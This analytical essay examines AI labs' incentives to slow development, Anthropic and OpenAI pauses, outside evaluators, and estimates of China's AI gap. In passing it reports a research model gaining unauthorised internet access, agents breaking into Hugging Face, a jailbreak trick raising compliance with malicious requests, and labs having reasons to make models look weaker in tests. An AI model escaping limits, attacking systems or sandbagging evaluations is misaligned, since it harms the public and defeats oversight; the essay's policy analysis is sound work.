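OpenAI's September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's managers may well have believed they were ahead, since they had both GPT-6 Astra and the internal model behind the mathematics manuscripts they published in October. But the incident is enough to explain the pause, which lasted only 11 days. At Epoch AI's average rate of progress, models improve by about 0.4 index points in that time, less than the uncertainty in a typical score. A lab that thought it was level with its rivals could have accepted that delay. OpenAI also kept releasing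 products, including two cheaper versions of Astra on the third day of the pause.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more, because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, a strong competing model, less than a week before the news came out. If OpenAI still thought it was ahead, it could expect to withstand the setback. If it thought Opus 5.5 had erased its lead, it accepted losing ground in a close race, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. OpenAI's internal estimates from that week would show which it believed, but they are not public.

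Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said in an essay that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes two other measures from the essay. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it had limited its staff's use of one model during further testing.

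Appendix A would probably not have required any of this. Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the gaps between labs are so small. Anthropic therefore seems to have been cautious without believing it had a significant lead, which is evidence against the view that only a lab with a comfortable lead will slow down.

Other pressures may have contributed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of its listing. Anthropic had also raised its money by then, so a bad reaction from investors would have hurt it less than it would have a month earlier. But the company was also moving more than 100 employees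 from building models to safety and security work, which would be a large step to take only for show.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Rumors about Anthropic's encryption research had spread over the weekend, and the company's entry into a major share index was also lifting demand, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution. But if investors had thought the delay would make Anthropic lose its position, the announcement would have put downward pressure on the price. Some may have taken the delay as a sign of confidence, since a lab that expects a rival to overtake it has more to lose by waiting.

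The delay may also be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a six-week delay to one model could cost Anthropic six weeks of sales from it while hardly slowing the research that determines its longer-term lead.

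### Slowing every lab at once

A lab would not need to know whether it was ahead if all the labs slowed down together. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures and the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

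Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12. He dismissed the 2023 campaign for a pause as premature but gave two reasons for changing course (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). AI was now helping to build its successors across the industry, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside the labs, having democratic governments and industry manage the pace of development together, and seeking international coordination. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its rivals.

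The essay came out nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when some investors were wondering whether Anthropic was losing its lead. A lab that is losing ground may have the most to gain from slowing everyone down, but a joint slowdown can also protect a leader by preserving the labs' current ranking, and Anthropic was still well ahead in revenue. The timing fits either motive, as well as Amodei's own explanation. Earlier in the year, Karnofsky had argued that the leading lab can most credibly propose a truce, because nobody can accuse it of trying to escape defeat.

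Amodei's second essay, in November, set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, a limit on AI improving itself, and a way to pace frontier AI development. The last two would affect leading labs differently from the labs behind them.

For the limit on self-improvement, Amodei suggested that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version, for models that "advance the frontier". If every lab has to wait after each new model it develops, a lab that is two months ahead stays about two months ahead. But if only models that beat everyone else's count as advancing the frontier, the leader waits and its followers do not. A lab would again have to judge whether it was ahead, and could avoid the wait by concluding that it was not. Lifland estimates that applying the longer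 waiting period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

Amodei considered two methods for pacing the frontier. Governments could limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, or they could block the training and release of models above certain capability levels until safeguards caught up. He preferred the second because it rewards labs for building safer technology. But the second method also restricts the leader first. Suppose one lab crosses a threshold three months before its rival and needs five months to develop the safeguards. The rival will reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and may be able to copy them once they exist. A leader that expects this has a reason to make its model look weaker in tests. Lifland prefers limits on computing power, which require inspectors to count chips but not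 to decide which model is more dangerous or which lab is ahead.

Until there is a law, Anthropic is relying partly on setting an example for its rivals. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. He concedes that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei does admit that a lab can set an example from second place. The disagreement depends partly on how much influence a lab would lose by slipping to second, which neither measures. Anthropic plans to publish its own policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace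 Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Whether outside evaluators could verify a lead

Anthropic has started giving evaluators from METR roughly the same access as employees. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's autumn assessment suggests what evaluators can do with such access. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

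That was enough to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving, but not how far ahead it was. To compare two labs' internal models, evaluators would need to get access to both labs and run the same tests in each. The comparison could also be sensitive to the data used. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the second explanation is right, benchmarks would understate Anthropic's position relative to other labs.

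Leads are also small compared with the likely errors in measuring them. If evaluators could estimate the position of each lab's best model with a standard error of one month, which is optimistic, the standard error of the gap between two labs would be √2, or about 1.4 months. The gap would then have to be about 2.8 months before evaluators could distinguish it from a tie with 95% confidence. If leads are as short as Amodei thinks, evaluators could confirm an unusually large one but would often have to call a smaller one uncertain. The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

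Secrecy is another obstacle. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence that would best prove a lead would often also help rivals close it. Evaluators could instead publish only whether a lead was longer than three months, but even that might change how hard rivals race.

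The evaluators' independence is also unresolved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the lab they evaluate. But Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that such work has no settled funding model and no standard for what evaluators may see or report. A lab would be reluctant to admit evaluators who also work inside its main rival unless it trusted them completely.

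Checking that a lab has paused is much easier than checking that it is ahead. Evaluators inside Anthropic could look at how the company is using its chips and confirm that the delayed training run has not started, without knowing anything about OpenAI. Rivals deciding whether to slow down as well would probably find that confirmation more useful than another promise.

Evaluators could also check what a lab's managers believe, which is what Anthropic's promise depends on. They could compare the safety assessment with launch plans, board papers and internal forecasts of rivals' releases. If managers had planned launches on the assumption that no competitor would catch up for six months, but the safety assessment reported no significant lead, the evaluators could report the contradiction without revealing anything about the models. They would need the right to publish this finding. In its autumn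 assessment, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted something important, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information.

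## How beliefs about China's progress weigh on American labs

METR's evaluators have worked inside Anthropic, but no American evaluator has that kind of access to DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of the leading Chinese labs. Americans therefore have to judge China's progress from released models, company statements and intelligence. They relied on similarly indirect evidence to judge the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, and greatly overestimated it.

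### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. US intelligence agencies judged in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 in 1961 and the United States 70. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, warned of this gap the same month and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

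President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the forecasts, because photographs from secret U-2 flights showed no large missile sites. But the flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he did not want to reveal them. Satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still well above the actual number, which was four.

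Belief in a missile gap raised American spending, though it is hard to say by how much. Eisenhower asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in extra defense money in January 1958 but resisted much larger demands. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but seven weeks later Kennedy asked Congress to fund more missile submarines and to double the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By that account, the build-up continued after 1961 because Americans feared what the Soviet Union might build next.

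The same fear of falling behind could outlast a good measurement of Chinese AI, since testing today's models reveals little about next year's. The incentives also resemble those behind the missile gap, when the US Air Force wanted money for missiles and Kennedy wanted votes. AI companies that want lighter regulation similarly gain from fear of China.

But the Soviet Union hid its missiles, while Chinese labs let anyone download many of their best models. The error is also smaller now. During the Cold War, Americans thought they were far behind the Soviet Union when they were ahead. Today most people agree that American labs lead, and they argue about whether the lead is closer to three months or eight.

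### DeepSeek R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that, like OpenAI's o1, works through a problem in steps before answering. Americans were most alarmed by a claim that R1 had cost less than $6 million to train, when American companies were investing billions.

The number came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model on which it built R1. V3's final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at a rent of $2 an hour:

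2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

DeepSeek wrote in the same report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei repeated a SemiAnalysis estimate, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, that the company had about 50,000 chips of various kinds. At $2 an hour each, renting that many chips for a year would cost about $876 million, or 157 times the figure in DeepSeek's report.

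Amodei also said that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, DeepSeek's $5.6 million run would have cost about $22 million a year earlier. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's engineering was impressive, but comparing one training run with a rival's whole budget made it look like a much bigger departure from the trend than it was.

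Investors reacted a week late, on Monday, January 27, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, erasing about $589 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The S&P 500 fell only 1.5%, so a general decline explains little of Nvidia's drop. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across US technology shares at $1 trillion.

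By January 27, R1 had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month, so that day is one of the clearest examples of beliefs changing while the models stayed the same. But the change was probably more in beliefs about chips than about who was ahead. Shares in Meta, which competes with DeepSeek, rose about 2% that day. Investors seem to have decided that AI would need fewer Nvidia chips, and the large American technology companies soon proved them wrong by keeping or raising their spending plans.

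The reaction inside American labs is less clear. Sam Altman promised to bring some releases forward, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) mentions reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on January 31, but Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that it was a couple of weeks away. In February, OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, which looks like a response to DeepSeek showing all of R1's reasoning. There is no good public evidence that any lab cut a particular safety test because of R1.

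President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Two weeks later in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But the administration already opposed AI regulation before R1 drew this reaction. Trump rescinded President Biden's safety reporting requirements on the day DeepSeek released R1, and ordered officials to remove obstacles to AI development three days later, before the market fell. R1 gave the administration a better argument for this policy, but it may have had more effect on export controls. In April 2025, the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as Amodei had urged in the ChinaTalk interview, though it reversed the decision in July.

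Later measurements suggest that people were closer to the truth about R1's ability than about its cost. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored about 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini at about 137 and the full o1 at about 143. OpenAI had released those models 130 and 34 days before R1, so DeepSeek was roughly one to four months behind. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests that found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But CAISI compared DeepSeek with newer models such as GPT-5, so its results don't show how close the race was in January.

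### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, caused a similar stir when it announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Analysts in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) said the model could narrow China's gap with the United States to within "weeks".

Moonshot itself made more modest claims, acknowledging that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026). But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking or advanced mathematics.

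Hacking was what the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published preliminary results on July 23, a week after the announcement:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks on which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, steps completed out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

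The American average on the first line comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap is large, but K3's overall hacking estimate was based only on ExploitBench. The network attack test also capped how much text each model could produce, which may have held K3 back because it reasons at length. K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

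The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which the public can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap for someone who wants to break into a computer, between K3 and an American model that refuses to help, may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

These results are compatible with Moonshot's, because the two sets of tests covered different skills, but they contradict the wider belief that K3 had nearly caught up in everything. They came out much sooner than CAISI's tests of R1, which took eight months, but officials still did not wait for them. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a summary of a news report from July 21, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that illicitly train on the output of American models.

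### How many months behind?

Most estimates of the gap are based on how long ago an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. In December, Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 93 days old on December 3.

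The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out.

CAISI runs its own tests. In 2026 it published estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched GLM-5.2 with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

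| Estimate | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, using Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, using Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 months |

The two middle estimates for K3 differ by a factor of more than three, although the same person made both in the same week. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index in October (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis then switched to harder tests, more of them private, and the model fell from fourth place to twelfth (祁 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary). Someone who checked the ranking before and after the switch would have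 thought China had suddenly lost ground.

Percentages are a worse way to express the gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. Stanford used Arena scores for its 2025 figure and probably did the same for the 2.7% figure. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the predicted votes unchanged but shrink a 2.7% gap between models near 1,500 points to 1.6%.

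A lag measured from past models also doesn't show how long China will need to match today's best American model. Extending Moonshot's trend, scaling01 projected that it would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced that model. Raschka's three-month figure covers only public models, so the actual lead could be longer, though Chinese labs may have unreleased models too.

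### The argument against slowing down

Opponents of AI legislation had said that if America slowed down, China would "just jump ahead and beat us", and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was "absolutely correct". Amodei's solution was a bigger lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its models safe and still be 18 months ahead. If it were only three months ahead, the same six months would leave it three months behind.

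Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senator Ted Cruz argued that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by regulating like Europe. Lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In mid-2026, Axios listed the fear of letting China take the lead among the main obstacles to a slowdown.

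The belief that America has only a short lead can support different policies. Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates* quotes a congressional report on DeepSeek in which an American AI executive said the lead was "closer to three months" than to the 18 that some claimed. A lead that short can be a reason to hurry, but also a reason to hold China back with export controls, which don't reduce American labs' testing time. Competing labs have even cooperated to hold China back. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint effort against distillation, or training a model on another model's output.

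Chinese executives who want more chips have an incentive to call the American lead large. In January 2026, AI leaders from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) said publicly that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed a shortage of chips. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) cites an analyst who suspected that they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips. Such statements are weak evidence of the gap's size, as are those of American executives who want less regulation and gain by calling the gap small.

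Despite having a close rival, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier" less than two weeks after Moonshot announced K3, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September. He had said in the ChinaTalk interview that compelling evidence of danger might change the calculation, and by September OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Whether there is a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished the danger of an actual race from the danger of race rhetoric. They warned that the rhetoric could discourage cooperation and push countries into racing even if they had not been. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence of a Chinese national drive to reach superintelligence first, and that the story of a race was helping American companies avoid regulation.

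The law professors Arbel and Tokson make three further points. First, a race needs a finish line, and AI development has none. Second, a leader can't keep its discoveries to itself for long. OpenAI kept o1's methods secret, but releasing the model showed everyone that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had its own four months later. So if America speeds up, it may speed China up too. Third, each side sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, so the belief that there is a race can start one.

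The obvious objection is that Chinese models really are close to American ones, whereas most of the supposed Soviet missiles did not exist. Anyone can download Kimi K3, and every 2026 estimate in the table above puts Chinese models within about eight months of American ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's figures in Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*, show the gap in hacking for freely downloadable models narrowing from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months.

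This is a good answer to anyone who says that China is no competition, but Arbel and Tokson's argument about leaking discoveries already assumes that China stays close. A strong Chinese model also doesn't show what the Chinese government wants. Brookings describes China's national AI programs as aimed largely at using AI in factories, health care, research and public services, although China's military has long wanted AI too.

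Arbel and Tokson's argument is weaker for self-improving AI, which they admit could produce a durable lead. In May 2026, they doubted that the gains would compound fast enough. By autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as a year before. 祁 suspects that self-improvement is one reason American labs have pulled ahead again. If so, being first could be worth more than Arbel and Tokson thought, which would strengthen the case for racing and make careless racing more dangerous.

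For a lab deciding whether to slow down, the current gap matters less than how it would change if the lab did. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese progress into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

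Suppose Chinese labs are four months behind and American labs stop improving their models for six months. If all Chinese progress is homegrown, China ends up two months ahead. If half of it comes from new American advances and stops when they do, China gains only three months and is still one month behind. In practice, the half that depends on American advances would not stop at once, because Chinese labs could keep learning from released models they had not yet matched. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large that share of progress is, so officials who are certain that a pause would or would not give China the lead are guessing.
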